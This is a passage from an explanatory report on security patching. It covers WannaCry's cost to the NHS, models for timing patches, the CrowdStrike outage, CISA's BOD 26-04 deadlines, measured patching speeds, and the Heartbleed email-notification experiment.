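- leaving the decision to users
- making patching compulsory
- paying a rebate to those who patch
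- taxing use of the software

For software that a company sells, they found that the rebate works best when the security risk and the cost of patching are both high, whether the aim is the good of society or the vendor's profit. When either is low, it is better to let users decide for themselves whether to patch.

A much simpler calculation than theirs, with invented figures, illustrates the idea. Suppose patching costs a hospital *c*, reduces its own expected losses by *a*, and reduces everybody else's by *b*. A hospital that considers only its own budget patches when *a* is greater than *c*, but society gains whenever *a* + *b* is greater than *c*. If *c* is £20,000, *a* is £15,000 and *b* is £30,000, the hospital doesn't install the patch, although doing so would reduce total expected losses by £45,000. With a rebate of £6,000, it would. If patching cost only £5,000, the hospital would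 do it without a rebate, and if the risk were so small that *a* and *b* totalled £3,000, it would be right not to patch.

Compulsion would also work for this hospital, but it goes wrong when costs differ. Another hospital might have to spend £100,000 because its supplier must retest a scanner after any update. A compulsory rule would make it spend that sum to prevent £45,000 of losses, whereas it would turn down a £6,000 rebate and leave the patch off. An article in Government Technology about the research reports that writing a duty to patch into the user's contract does not work, and quotes Tunca on the staff time and money that patches require. A later paper by August, Dao and Kim (2018) examines another incentive, in which the vendor gives a discount to customers who accept automatic updates and charges more to those who want to decide for themselves. Hospitals would probably pay the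 higher price to keep the right to wait, because their equipment is delicate.

The model fits the NHS only in part. Users must know roughly what risk they are running to respond to incentives as the model predicts, but NHS Digital found that trusts tended to overestimate how ready they were for an attack. It attributed this to a poor understanding of the danger rather than neglect. If a hospital thinks that patching will save it £2,000 when the true figure is £15,000, a £6,000 rebate will not persuade it to patch. An inspector who tells it the true figure might help more, as might an order to patch. The infected trusts also bore heavy losses themselves, so the externality cannot be the only reason they had not patched.

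### What the attack cost

At the 2018 hearing, MPs asked what WannaCry had cost the NHS, and officials said they did not know and saw little use in finding out. Stevens thought hospitals would not welcome another set of forms. Morse replied that having some idea of the cost was part of normal accountability, and Shaw conceded that a local IT manager could use a rough figure to argue for spending on defences.

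That October the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put the total cost of the attack at £92 million. This included £19 million for disrupted care, on the assumption that the attack had disrupted 1% of NHS care for a week. Another £0.5 million was for computer support during the attack, based on five days of a specialist's time at each of the 80 trusts. The remaining £72 million, nearly four-fifths of the widely quoted total, was for restoring systems over the following weeks and had the weakest evidence behind it. The department estimated what an average organisation would need according to its size and how badly the attack had disrupted it, but had only a few anecdotal reports of actual spending to go on and described the result as approximate.

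*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records to estimate the value of the activity lost. It compared activity in the week of the attack with other days from April to June, at infected and uninfected trusts, and priced the difference at standard NHS rates. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day and cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments over the week. The lost activity was worth £5.9 million (95% confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million). If the worm had infected every trust to the same extent, the figure would have been about £35 million.

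This estimate is much firmer than the department's £19 million for lost care, but it leaves out GP practices and all the repair work. It also relies on a comparison with uninfected trusts. Some of those trusts had lost activity too, which would make the estimate too low, and others had taken in diverted patients, which would make it too high for the NHS as a whole. Across all trusts combined, the researchers found no significant fall in activity. They also found no rise in deaths in emergency departments, but they call this a crude measure of harm, and it would miss the harm from a cancer diagnosis delayed by a few weeks.

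### NotPetya and the new powers

On 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry and 105 days after the patch was released, a second worm, NotPetya, used the same flaw. It destroyed the computer systems of several multinational companies, which had to rebuild them from scratch. Many machines evidently still lacked the patch, even though WannaCry had been widely reported. NotPetya could also steal passwords from an infected computer and use them to log in to patched ones, so a company that had missed a few machines could lose almost all its systems.

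NotPetya did not hit the NHS, and Shaw credited the repair work done after WannaCry. Shaw may be right, but NotPetya first spread through a hacked update to a Ukrainian accounting program that English hospitals had little reason to use, so it did little to test their defences.

The government has since given the national bodies more authority. From late 2017 trusts had to confirm within 48 hours that they had a plan for acting on a serious alert. This closed part of the gap but did not ensure that they installed the patch. The CQC began to consider data security when judging how well a trust was led. In May 2018 new network security regulations allowed the Department of Health and Social Care to act against trusts that did not do enough to protect their systems. By that October assessors had made 265 on-site visits. The department required every trust to have a visit by March 2019 and to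 draw up a plan for meeting the standard that all of them had failed. It reported that trusts were doing well on the requirements for staff and procedures but still struggled with those for technology.

NHS Digital, which once had power only to advise, became part of NHS England in 2023. Since 2024 large NHS organisations have had to assess themselves against the National Cyber Security Centre's framework for essential services. The rules have been slower to cover suppliers. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the 2018 regulations to those that manage other organisations' computer systems.

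## Deciding how soon to install a patch

Every operator has to weigh the risk of leaving a patch off against the risk of installing it, as Smart described for hospitals. After a month without complaints, a patch is safer to install than it was on the first day, because thousands of other organisations have tried it. But attackers have also had that month to study the flaw and write an exploit, so the longer an operator waits, the greater the risk of a break-in before the patch is installed.

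The people who argue about when to patch are often responsible for only one of the two risks. Companies judge their IT staff on how rarely systems go down and their security staff on how rarely intruders get in. Adam Shostack, a security engineer, traces the "huge fights" over patching to these different priorities. The argument is easier to settle if both sides express their risk in money.

### Adding the two costs

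An expected cost is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. The *expected breakage cost* of a patch is the chance that it will cause a serious regression, multiplied by what the regression would cost. The *expected attack cost* is the chance that someone will break in through the flaw before the operator installs the patch, multiplied by what the break-in would cost. If the operator installs the patch on day *t*, the total is

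*p*(*t*) × *B* + *q*(*t*) × *A*

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of a regression from a patch installed on that day, *B* is its cost, *q*(*t*) is the chance of a break-in before that day, and *A* is the cost of the break-in. As *t* grows, *p* falls and *q* rises. The best day to install is the one with the lowest total.

Suppose the council from the earlier example has a patch for its tax system. All the figures here are invented. If the council installs the patch today, there is a 4% chance of a regression costing £200,000, so the expected breakage cost is £8,000. If it waits 14 days, other users will have found most of the patch's faults, so the chance falls to 1% and the expected cost to £2,000. A break-in through the flaw that the patch fixes would cost £2 million.

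At a daily break-in risk of 0.1%, each day of waiting has an expected cost of £2,000. Waiting a fortnight then costs £28,000 in attack risk and £2,000 in breakage risk, a total of about £30,000, so the council should install the patch today. At 0.01% a day, the attack risk over the fortnight falls to £2,800 and the total to £4,800, so waiting is cheaper. The two choices cost the same at a daily risk of about 0.02%, or one in 4,700, where the added attack risk equals the £6,000 that waiting saves on breakage. The right decision therefore depends on whether the daily risk is nearer to one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, which few operators could say.

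That comparison considers only two dates. If the chance of a regression halves every seven days, it still falls from 4% to 1% in a fortnight, but waiting helps most in the first few days. The first day's wait cuts the expected breakage cost by about £750, and the fourteenth day's by about £200. At a break-in risk of 0.01% a day, each day's wait costs £200, so the council should install the patch after about two weeks. At 0.1%, each day's wait costs £2,000, so it should install the patch immediately. At 0.03%, installing today is better than waiting a fortnight, but waiting about three days is slightly better than either.

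An expected-cost calculation also gives no extra weight to a small chance of ruin. An organisation that could not survive losing £2 million should install the patch sooner than the calculation indicates.

### The case for ten or thirty days

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues tried to quantify this trade-off in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002). They argued that administrators who delay patches are often making a rational choice, and that helping them choose well would be more useful than scolding them.

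"Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime" examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001 to find out how often patches fail. Vendors had issued no patch for 24 of them. They later revised or withdrew 20 of the other 112 patches, or 18%, and three of the replacements were also faulty. Adam Shostack, a co-author, later remarked that administrators remember bad patches better than good ones, so their impression of the failure rate is probably too high.

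Half of the 20 faults were found within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days and the slowest took 500. On these numbers, a patch that had gone 17.5 days without a correction still had about a one in ten chance of needing one later. The researchers plotted how quickly problems were found, and the curve flattened at about 10 days and again at about 30. They recommended those two times to administrators who could not work out a better one themselves.

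These dates are based only on the quality of the patches. Beattie and colleagues could not measure the chance of a break-in, so they told administrators to estimate it for their own sites. The researchers' nearest evidence came from decoy machines on the internet, where an old Linux system with well-known flaws could be broken into within a few days. They also warned that the bends in the curve might be due to chance because they had studied so few patches.

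The 18% figure may overstate or understate how often patches do damage. The researchers counted one Windows patch as faulty for the whole six months before its correction, though it worked properly for the first four, until Microsoft released a larger update that conflicted with it. An operator who never installed the larger update would have had no trouble. On the other hand, the researchers may have missed some corrections that vendors announced separately.

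Their formula also does not always minimise the total expected cost. They advise installing a patch as soon as the expected cost of doing so is no greater than the expected cost of leaving it off, which is where the two risk curves cross. In the council's case, at a break-in risk of 0.01% a day, the curves cross on day 12, when the total is within £50 of the minimum. At 0.1% a day, they cross on day three, when the total is about £12,000, although installing at once would have cost £8,000. Following their rule can therefore mean waiting when the danger is so high that any delay adds to the expected cost.

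Waiting also works only if other people do not. Beattie and colleagues note in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it, since nobody would be using the patch and finding its faults. (They did not expect everyone to listen.)

### Testing delay against real attacks

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) provides some of the missing evidence about attacks. Its database, compiled from more than 500 reports and blog posts, covers 86 *advanced persistent threats* (skilled groups that pursue chosen targets and often work for governments) and about 350 of their campaigns between 2008 and 2020.

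The researchers then worked out which campaigns could have succeeded against companies with different updating habits. The test covered five Windows programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Acrobat Reader. One imaginary company installed each new version immediately, and others waited one, three or seven months. A third kind updated only after someone published a vulnerability in the version it had. For each month, they checked whether a known campaign exploited the version a company would have been running.

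Compared with updating immediately, waiting a month multiplied the odds of compromise by 4.9 and waiting three months by 9.1. The probability of compromise rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If a company that updated immediately had a 14% chance of compromise, a company that waited a month would have a chance of about 44%, not the 69% that comes from multiplying 14% by 4.9.

An attacked company that updated immediately was still open to compromise between 14% and 33% of the time, because some campaigns used flaws before a fix existed. In 190 of the campaigns, the reports mention no software vulnerability, and the attackers mostly relied on deceptive emails. Most of the campaigns that did use a vulnerability used one that was already public.

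"Software Updates Strategies: a Quantitative Evaluation against Advanced Persistent Threats" found that a company could install only the versions that fixed publicly known vulnerabilities, 12% of all updates, with no significant change in its odds of being compromised compared with a company that installed every version. Skipping updates that only add features therefore seems to add little security risk, and it leaves fewer chances for an update to break something.

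Most of the dates in the reports give only a month, so the study cannot distinguish a three-day wait from a ten-day one. It also measures the chance of compromise only for a company that one of these groups has already chosen to attack. Most companies are not in that position on most days, and Di Tizio and colleagues cite earlier research that found slow updating less dangerous against attackers who use the same old exploits on everyone. The 4.9 is therefore more relevant to a defence contractor than to a garden centre, which can reasonably discount it.

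### Exploits that come before the patch

Attackers have become much faster since 2002. Google's threat researchers track the *time to exploit*, the average gap between the release of a patch and the first known use of the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this gap was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a summary of the annual report by its security company Mandiant, estimates it at minus seven days for 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers were using the flaw before its patch came out.

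Patching can still prevent many attacks when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. If attackers exploited six flaws 15 days before the patch and four flaws five days after it, the average would be minus seven days, but an operator who patched promptly could have prevented every attack on the last four. A patch also protects against attackers who start using a flaw later. In 2025, at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint before Microsoft had patched them, and three more began doing so afterwards.

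The figures undermine the assumption in Beattie and colleagues' model that the danger starts low on the day a patch is released and then grows. When attackers already have a working exploit, the daily risk may be highest on the first day, which makes a wait of 10 or 30 days hard to defend. Even a flaw that nobody has used yet may soon be exploited, because language models can now do patch diffing quickly.

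However, the average covers only flaws that attackers exploited. Mandiant (2026) also draws its data from its own investigations of targeted attacks, which are not a random sample of the world's computers. Delaying a patch does no harm if nobody ever exploits the flaw, but the operator has to decide before knowing whether anyone will.

### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

Installing every patch immediately is also risky. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, which checks for signs of an attack. The software tried to read a 21st value from a list that held only 20. Because Falcon runs at the deepest level of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands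 of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

Many of the crashed machines could not run long enough to download the correction, so staff had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

The file was a configuration update with new rules for recognising attacks. It removed no vulnerability, so it was not a security patch. The outage shows how large *B*, the cost of a regression, can become when one supplier updates millions of machines at once, but it is not evidence of how often security patches fail.

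Customers could not have avoided the CrowdStrike outage by delaying new versions. CrowdStrike let them stay one or two versions behind on the main program, but that setting did not apply to the files that caused the outage, which it sent to everyone at once so that the program could recognise the latest attacks.

CrowdStrike had not used a *staged rollout* for the file, though it later promised to do so. In a staged rollout, an operator or vendor installs an update on a small group of machines, waits to see whether anything breaks, and then moves on to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed.

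Installing a patch in stages can make a long wait unnecessary. Suppose the council installs its patch on 20 of its 2,000 machines, watches them for a day and then installs it on the rest. Suppose also that the loss from a regression is proportional to the number of machines affected, and that the one-day trial catches half of all regressions. A regression caught in the trial then costs £2,000, and one that is missed costs the full £200,000. With a 2% chance of each, the expected cost of breakage is £4,040. At the higher break-in risk of 0.1% a day, the extra day adds about £2,000. The total is about £6,000, compared with £8,000 for installing everywhere at once and £30,000 for waiting a fortnight.

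The advantage disappears if the trial catches fewer than about a quarter of the regressions. A trial would have caught the CrowdStrike fault within minutes, but some faults appear only when the accounts department closes the books at the end of the month. The 20 machines also need to resemble the rest, because a trial confined to the IT department's laptops will not reveal much about the tax system.

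### Deciding which patches come first

An operator with thousands of missing patches cannot do this calculation for each one. Carpenter (2026) writes in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* that attackers publicly exploit about 1% of vulnerabilities. He works for a company that sells software with fewer known flaws, and he gives no source for the figure, which depends heavily on whether failed attempts count. Even if the true share is several times higher, most patches fix vulnerabilities that attackers never exploit.

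Operators have traditionally patched the vulnerabilities with the highest severity scores first, but these scores do not measure how likely attackers are to use a vulnerability. Suppose an operator has 10,000 open vulnerabilities, 100 of which attackers will eventually use, and can fix 1,000 a month. If staff choose at random, they will fix about 10 of those 100 in the first month. If 4,000 of the vulnerabilities have high scores, including 80 of the 100, and staff choose 1,000 at random from that group, they will fix about 20 and leave about 80 open.

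The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by the industry body FIRST, estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model trained on past attacks, and FIRST updates the scores daily as new information arrives, such as the publication of an exploit. The estimate covers attacks anywhere in the world, so a vulnerable machine with no network connection faces a much lower risk than the score suggests.

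CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list contains flaws that attackers have already used. A listing is therefore firmer evidence than a prediction, but it comes too late for the organisations attacked first.

In the timing model's terms, severity mostly indicates how costly a break-in would be, while EPSS and the KEV list indicate how likely one is. All three leave out what the operator uses the machine for and who can reach it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs recommends combining the KEV list and EPSS with knowledge of the operator's own systems.

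### CISA's deadlines for federal agencies

On 10 June 2026 CISA turned several of these considerations into a rule that civilian federal agencies must follow. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, sets the deadline for each vulnerability on each machine according to four questions:

- Is the machine publicly exposed, meaning that outsiders can reach it over a network such as the internet?
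- Is the vulnerability on the KEV list?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does a successful attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

There are 16 possible combinations of answers. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people implementing the directive, sets out the deadline for each:

| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if not on KEV list | Deadline if on KEV list |
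|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

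"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. The forensic check is the search for an earlier break-in. The deadline is always three days when three or more answers are dangerous. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, gave this as the general rule in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. The three days are calendar days, so a patch released on a Friday may be due on Monday.

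Some accounts of the directive differ from the table. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), from Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, says that agencies must patch every KEV-listed flaw that gives total control within three days and do a forensic check. According to CERT/CC, an agency has 14 days to patch such a flaw and need not do the check if outsiders cannot reach the machine and attackers cannot automate the exploit.

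An agency can change its deadline by changing the answers that determine it. If a public server has an automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control but is not on the KEV list, the agency has three days to patch it. Taking the server off the internet extends the deadline to 60 days. If CISA then adds the flaw to the KEV list, the deadline returns to three days and the agency must also do a forensic check.

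When the agency has to make that check, the guidance accompanying the directive recommends collecting the contents of a machine's memory before patching it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Restarting the machine to complete the patch could destroy the evidence. Staff should collect the memory and install the patch within 24 hours of the flaw's addition to the KEV list, and write a report on any intrusion within 72 hours.

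CISA hopes that agencies will find time for the urgent patches by postponing the rest. Its analysis of one large agency found that 1% of the vulnerabilities had a three-day deadline and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. That leaves roughly 39% with a deadline of 14 or 60 days. AFCEA gives nearly the same percentages for federal agencies in general, but a single agency is weak evidence for a general claim. An agency with more public websites would probably have more urgent patches to install.

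The directive's four questions cover the attack side of the timing model reasonably well. Exposure, KEV status and automation all affect the chance of a break-in, and the degree of control affects how much damage it does. The questions leave out the chance that the patch will break something and the machine's importance to the agency, so a payroll server and a lobby screen can have the same deadline. Three days leaves time for a short staged rollout, but not for the 10-day wait that Beattie and colleagues recommended.

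The flaw that WannaCry exploited gave attackers total control, and they could automate the attack, as they did with the worm. Under these deadlines, counted from the release of the patch, a computer with file sharing open to the internet would have needed the patch within three days. A computer reachable only from inside the hospital network would have had 60 days, so it could still have been unpatched when WannaCry arrived on day 59. CISA could have shortened that 60-day deadline by listing the flaw, but the publication of the exploit in April would not have been enough for a listing.

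The rule also depends on information that agencies may not have. CISA says it publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE number, but Carpenter says the data on automation and control have not traditionally covered every CVE, and few commercial scanners can use those data. Each agency must work out for itself which machines are publicly exposed. An agency with an inventory like Equifax's could give a vulnerable server the wrong deadline or no deadline.

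Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has told providers to adopt matching rules by the same date. Butera believes three days is achievable and says this is why CISA did not choose 24 hours. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

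## How quickly patches are installed, and what speeds it up

Whether more than a hundred federal agencies can patch within three days depends partly on how long organisations take now. Three analyses of flaws on CISA's KEV list give median times of 9 days, 43 days and about six months, but all three may be right because each measures something different.

### Ways of counting

A slow patching record can look good when unpatched servers are counted as a share of all servers rather than of those first found vulnerable. *Heartbleed in Österreich* (2014), by Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, reports that in April 1,850 web servers under the country's .at domain had Heartbleed, a flaw in the software that encrypts web connections. At the end of July, more than three months later, 740 of them (40%) still had it. Those 740 were only 1.31% of the tested servers that offered encryption,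 and 0.59% of all web servers.

The 40% is the better measure of how well people patched, because a server that never had the flaw needed no patch. The 0.59% is more useful for estimating how likely a given Austrian website is to be vulnerable.

Measuring speed is harder because some machines never get the patch. Suppose the council has a flaw on ten machines. Its staff fix four of them after 5, 10, 15 and 20 days, and the other six are still vulnerable on day 100. The median for the four finished repairs is 12.5 days, but the median for all ten machines is more than 100 days. A council could therefore report a short median for finished repairs even if it never patched its difficult machines.

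Some flaws are still unpatched when a study ends, just as some patients have not recovered when a medical trial ends. Medical researchers handle this with *survival analysis*, which includes each unfinished case for as long as it was observed. Applied to patching, it produces a curve of the share of flaws still open after each week. The curve usually falls steeply at first and then flattens, leaving machines that may never get the patch.

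The shortest of the three medians is from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, an article by Abbasi (2026) for Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners. The middle one is from Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report. The longest is from *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* by Edwards (2024), who works for Bitsight, a company that scans the whole internet from outside.

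| Source | Year of data | What counts as one case | Median time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi | 2025 | One flaw on one machine | 9 days |
| Verizon | 2025 | One flaw on every affected machine in an organisation | 43 days |
| Edwards | 2023 | One flaw at one organisation, seen from the internet | 174 days |

Patching the last machine in an organisation takes longer than patching a typical one, which probably explains much of the gap between 9 and 43 days. Edwards also includes organisations that have never bought a scanner, which are likely to patch more slowly than those that have. His survival analysis also counts unfinished cases when estimating the median.

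Some of the six months arises because Bitsight could detect certain flaws only years after their patches came out, so it mostly saw systems that were still unpatched by then. In its data, operators fixed Heartbleed by CISA's deadline 0.44% of the time. Most of the affected servers had been patched in 2014, seven years before the KEV list existed.

### Verizon's figures for 2025

Verizon combined scanner records from more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully remediated 26% of the KEV flaws found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11.

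The 26% is the share of cases in which an organisation had patched every affected machine, not the share of vulnerable machines that were patched. In another 16% of cases organisations had done nothing, so in the remaining 58% they had patched only some of the machines.

This is a strict test, especially for a large organisation. Suppose a flaw is on 67 machines and each has a 98% chance of getting the patch, independently of the others. The chance that all 67 get it is 0.98 to the 67th power, or about 26%. An operator that patched 98% of its machines could therefore do no better than Verizon's average. (In practice failures cluster, as they did at Equifax, so the same 98% would produce more complete successes than this.)

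Organisations with many flaws also have more weight in the 26% figure. It is based on 515,170 cases, far more than the roughly 1,500 flaws on the KEV list, so each case is apparently one flaw at one organisation. That averages about 37 cases per organisation, more than twice the median of 16, so a minority with long lists of flaws must be pulling up the average. If that minority did worse one year, the 26% would fall even if everyone else did as well as before.

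The 43-day median can only describe the repairs that organisations finished. They finished barely a quarter of all cases, so the median for all cases is unknown, but it must be longer than the period the records cover. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls the 43 days a mean, which would be a different measure, because a few machines patched after two years would raise a mean considerably and hardly affect a median.

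Organisations that pay for scanning probably care more about patching than those that don't, so patching overall may be worse than in this sample. A scanner also reports only the flaws it can detect on the machines it reaches.

Verizon's best-known finding is that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, which made this the most common starting point. The share that began with stolen passwords or other credentials fell from 22% to 13%, though three points of that fall came from the addition of a new category. The percentages cover about 20,000 breaches and exclude those caused by employees' mistakes or misuse.

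Prompt patching would not have prevented all of that 31%, because some attackers used flaws before a patch existed. The increase may be partly due to Verizon gathering more records in bulk from large extortion and spying campaigns, because a single campaign can use the same flaw against hundreds of victims.

### More flaws or slower work

In about a billion Qualys records, 35% of flaws were still unfixed after 28 days in 2025, up from 27% in 2024, counting each flaw on each machine separately. Verizon and Abbasi both rely on these records but disagree about the cause of the increase. Verizon concludes that organisations collectively got worse at patching, but that the volume of flaws was the deciding factor. Abbasi says that defenders' effort did not fall at all and that only their workload grew.

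The number of recorded instances rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 295.8 million in 2024 and 527.3 million in 2025, while the number of organisations stayed roughly the same. Based on these figures, operators closed about 216 million instances within 28 days in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of 59%, while the total rose by 78%.

The number of instances is a poor measure of effort, however. An administrator can patch 10,000 identical laptops with one command, while a single old server may take a week. The number of distinct flaws at the median organisation rose by 45%, which may be closer to the increase in work. Abbasi also has a reason to prefer his explanation, because Qualys sells the automation he recommends.

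Even a modest increase in work can produce a large backlog. If the council's staff can deal with 20 flaws a week, they keep up when 18 arrive. When 25 arrive, they still deal with 20, so five are left over each week. After a year the backlog is 260 flaws, or 13 weeks' work.

In every year of the data, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open after seven days. This more likely reflects how fast organisations patch when most flaws get ordinary treatment than how fast they could. Verizon suggests it may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that no organisation relying on human approval can beat. That seems too strong, because nearly half of England's GP practices installed the WannaCry patch over one weekend when ordered to, after leaving it uninstalled for two months.

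The tail settled at 9% in 2025, or about 47 million instances. Attackers still target old flaws. Of the 1,526 flaws on the KEV list in February 2026, 991 had shown signs of exploitation in the previous 12 months. Nearly half of those were attacked almost constantly, on 96% of days on average, and four-fifths of that group dated from before 2024.

An operator with a backlog of unpatched flaws can still prioritize them by how recently each was attacked. Verizon found that the chance of renewed attacks on a flaw roughly halves after 30 days without any, halves again by 90 days and again by about nine months. After a year without attacks, the flaw is about as likely to be attacked as one that nobody has ever exploited.

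### Heartbleed

Unlike these figures, *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) tracked a single patch from its release, using repeated scans of the whole internet and of the million most popular websites.

Heartbleed was a memory-safety flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use for encryption. An OpenSSL feature lets a browser check that a connection is still open by sending a short message, along with the message's length, for the server to send back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. Someone who sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000 got back that byte and whatever came after it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the private key a site uses to prove its identity.

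The OpenSSL project released the patch, which added a length check, on 7 April 2014. Attackers were trying to exploit the flaw within 22 hours. Between 24% and 55% of the popular sites that offered encryption had been vulnerable. The range is wide because the researchers had to estimate how many sites used the feature, which few people had paid attention to beforehand.

At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable, and all 100 had patched within 48 hours. Across the top million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days, which means that operators had already fixed between half and four-fifths of the affected sites.

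Patching slowed sharply after two weeks. On 4 June, 58 days after the patch was released, 3.1% of servers were still vulnerable. That is 27% of the share that was vulnerable two days after the release, and between 6% and 13% of the original share. These figures are slightly too low because the researchers' scanner recorded a server as safe whenever the test timed out. They estimated that it missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers.

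A patched server was not necessarily safe. If attackers had already copied its private key, they could still impersonate the site, so the operator also needed a new key and a new certificate. Of the popular sites still vulnerable after two days, 73% had patched a month later, but only 10% had replaced their certificates. One in seven of the sites that replaced certificates kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Fewer than 9% had patched and replaced both the key and the certificate. Not every site had lost its key, and the most careful operators had probably taken all these steps before the first scan.

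### An email to the operator

Three weeks after the patch, Durumeric and colleagues began emailing the people responsible for the roughly 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable. They looked up a contact address for each network and divided the contacts at random into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April and the second on 7 May. The email explained the flaw, linked to a repair guide and listed the recipient's own vulnerable machines.

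After one day, 20.6% of the contacts in the first group, which had been emailed, had begun to patch, compared with 10.8% in the group that had heard nothing. After eight days, 39.5% and 26.8% had begun. Reports of the experiment usually describe this as a 47% increase, which is a difference of about 13 percentage points. Among the 2,308 contacts in the first group, that comes to roughly 290 who began patching by then because of the email.

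The early email went to a randomly chosen group, so the difference is evidence that the email caused the extra patching. The measure of success was generous, though. A contact had "begun to patch" if at least one of its listed machines was no longer vulnerable, and some contacts had thousands. The researchers also left out embedded devices such as cameras and printers, whose owners often could not patch them. Both groups reached about 57% within a couple of weeks of the second round of emails, so the experiment shows that a notice leads to earlier patching, but not whether it gets the slowest contacts to patch sooner.

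Surprisingly, an email helped even though Heartbleed had been in the news for three weeks. All 17 recipients who answered a follow-up survey had already known about the flaw and done something about it. The most common reasons they gave for the remaining vulnerable machines were that they did not control them directly or that their own scans had missed them.

This may also explain why the emails did better than the notices at Equifax or the alerts to NHS trusts. Those were general warnings, and recipients had to find out whether they had the flaw, whereas the emails listed the affected machines. But the experiment had no group that received a general warning, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the list.

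### Automatic updates

Automatic updating removes most of the work that an email leaves to the recipient. The vendor's software detects the patch, determines that it is needed and installs it without asking anyone. In the seven-step example, where each step had a 95% chance of success, about 70% of machines completed all seven steps. If automatic updating removed the first three steps and the installation, three would remain, and about 86% of machines (0.95 cubed) would complete them.

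Automatic updates suit browsers and phones because millions of people run nearly identical copies, the vendor knows which version each one has, and a failed update usually inconveniences one person. A server may run software that the operator has customised, and restarting it interrupts everyone who uses the service. Many server applications also contain their own copies of libraries, as Equifax's portal did, and an automatic update to the operating system will not change those.

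Durumeric and colleagues point out that Heartbleed patching levelled off in 2014 even though automatic updates existed for some servers. But their scans also show that patching can go much faster when one organisation maintains many machines. Ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting or cloud companies, held 57% of the vulnerable servers. Several of these companies patched their systems on 22 and 23 April, and the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers on the internet fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in 24 hours. It had fallen much more slowly when thousands of separate operators were deciding for themselves.

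One update can also include many fixes. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with the help of an AI model. Users received all of the fixes by restarting the browser once, whereas an operator would have needed months to assess 271 patches individually.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of automatic updates. Browsers are easier to patch than payroll servers with or without automatic updates, and the hosting companies differed from small operators in staff and skill as well as in central control. A better test would turn on automatic updates for randomly chosen users of the same program. Still, the case for automatic updates depends less on statistics than the case for deadlines does, because it is fairly clear how automatic updates remove the steps where people fail.

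The main objection to automatic updates is that a bad update can reach everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's did. A staged rollout reduces that risk without requiring each user to decide whether to install it.

### Deadlines for government agencies

CISA's BOD 22-01, the directive that established the KEV list in November 2021, set deadlines for federal agencies to fix each flaw on the list. Most deadlines seem to have been two or three weeks, but some urgent flaws had one week and many older ones had six months. CISA wanted agencies to concentrate on flaws that attackers had used, which were fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. BOD 26-04 replaced the directive in June 2026.

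Edwards compared federal agencies, which are legally required to meet the KEV deadlines, with organisations that are free to ignore them. His data cover 1.4 million organisations in 2023 and the 195 KEV flaws that Bitsight could detect from outside. On average, agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met the deadline 53.6% of the time and other organisations 34.2%.

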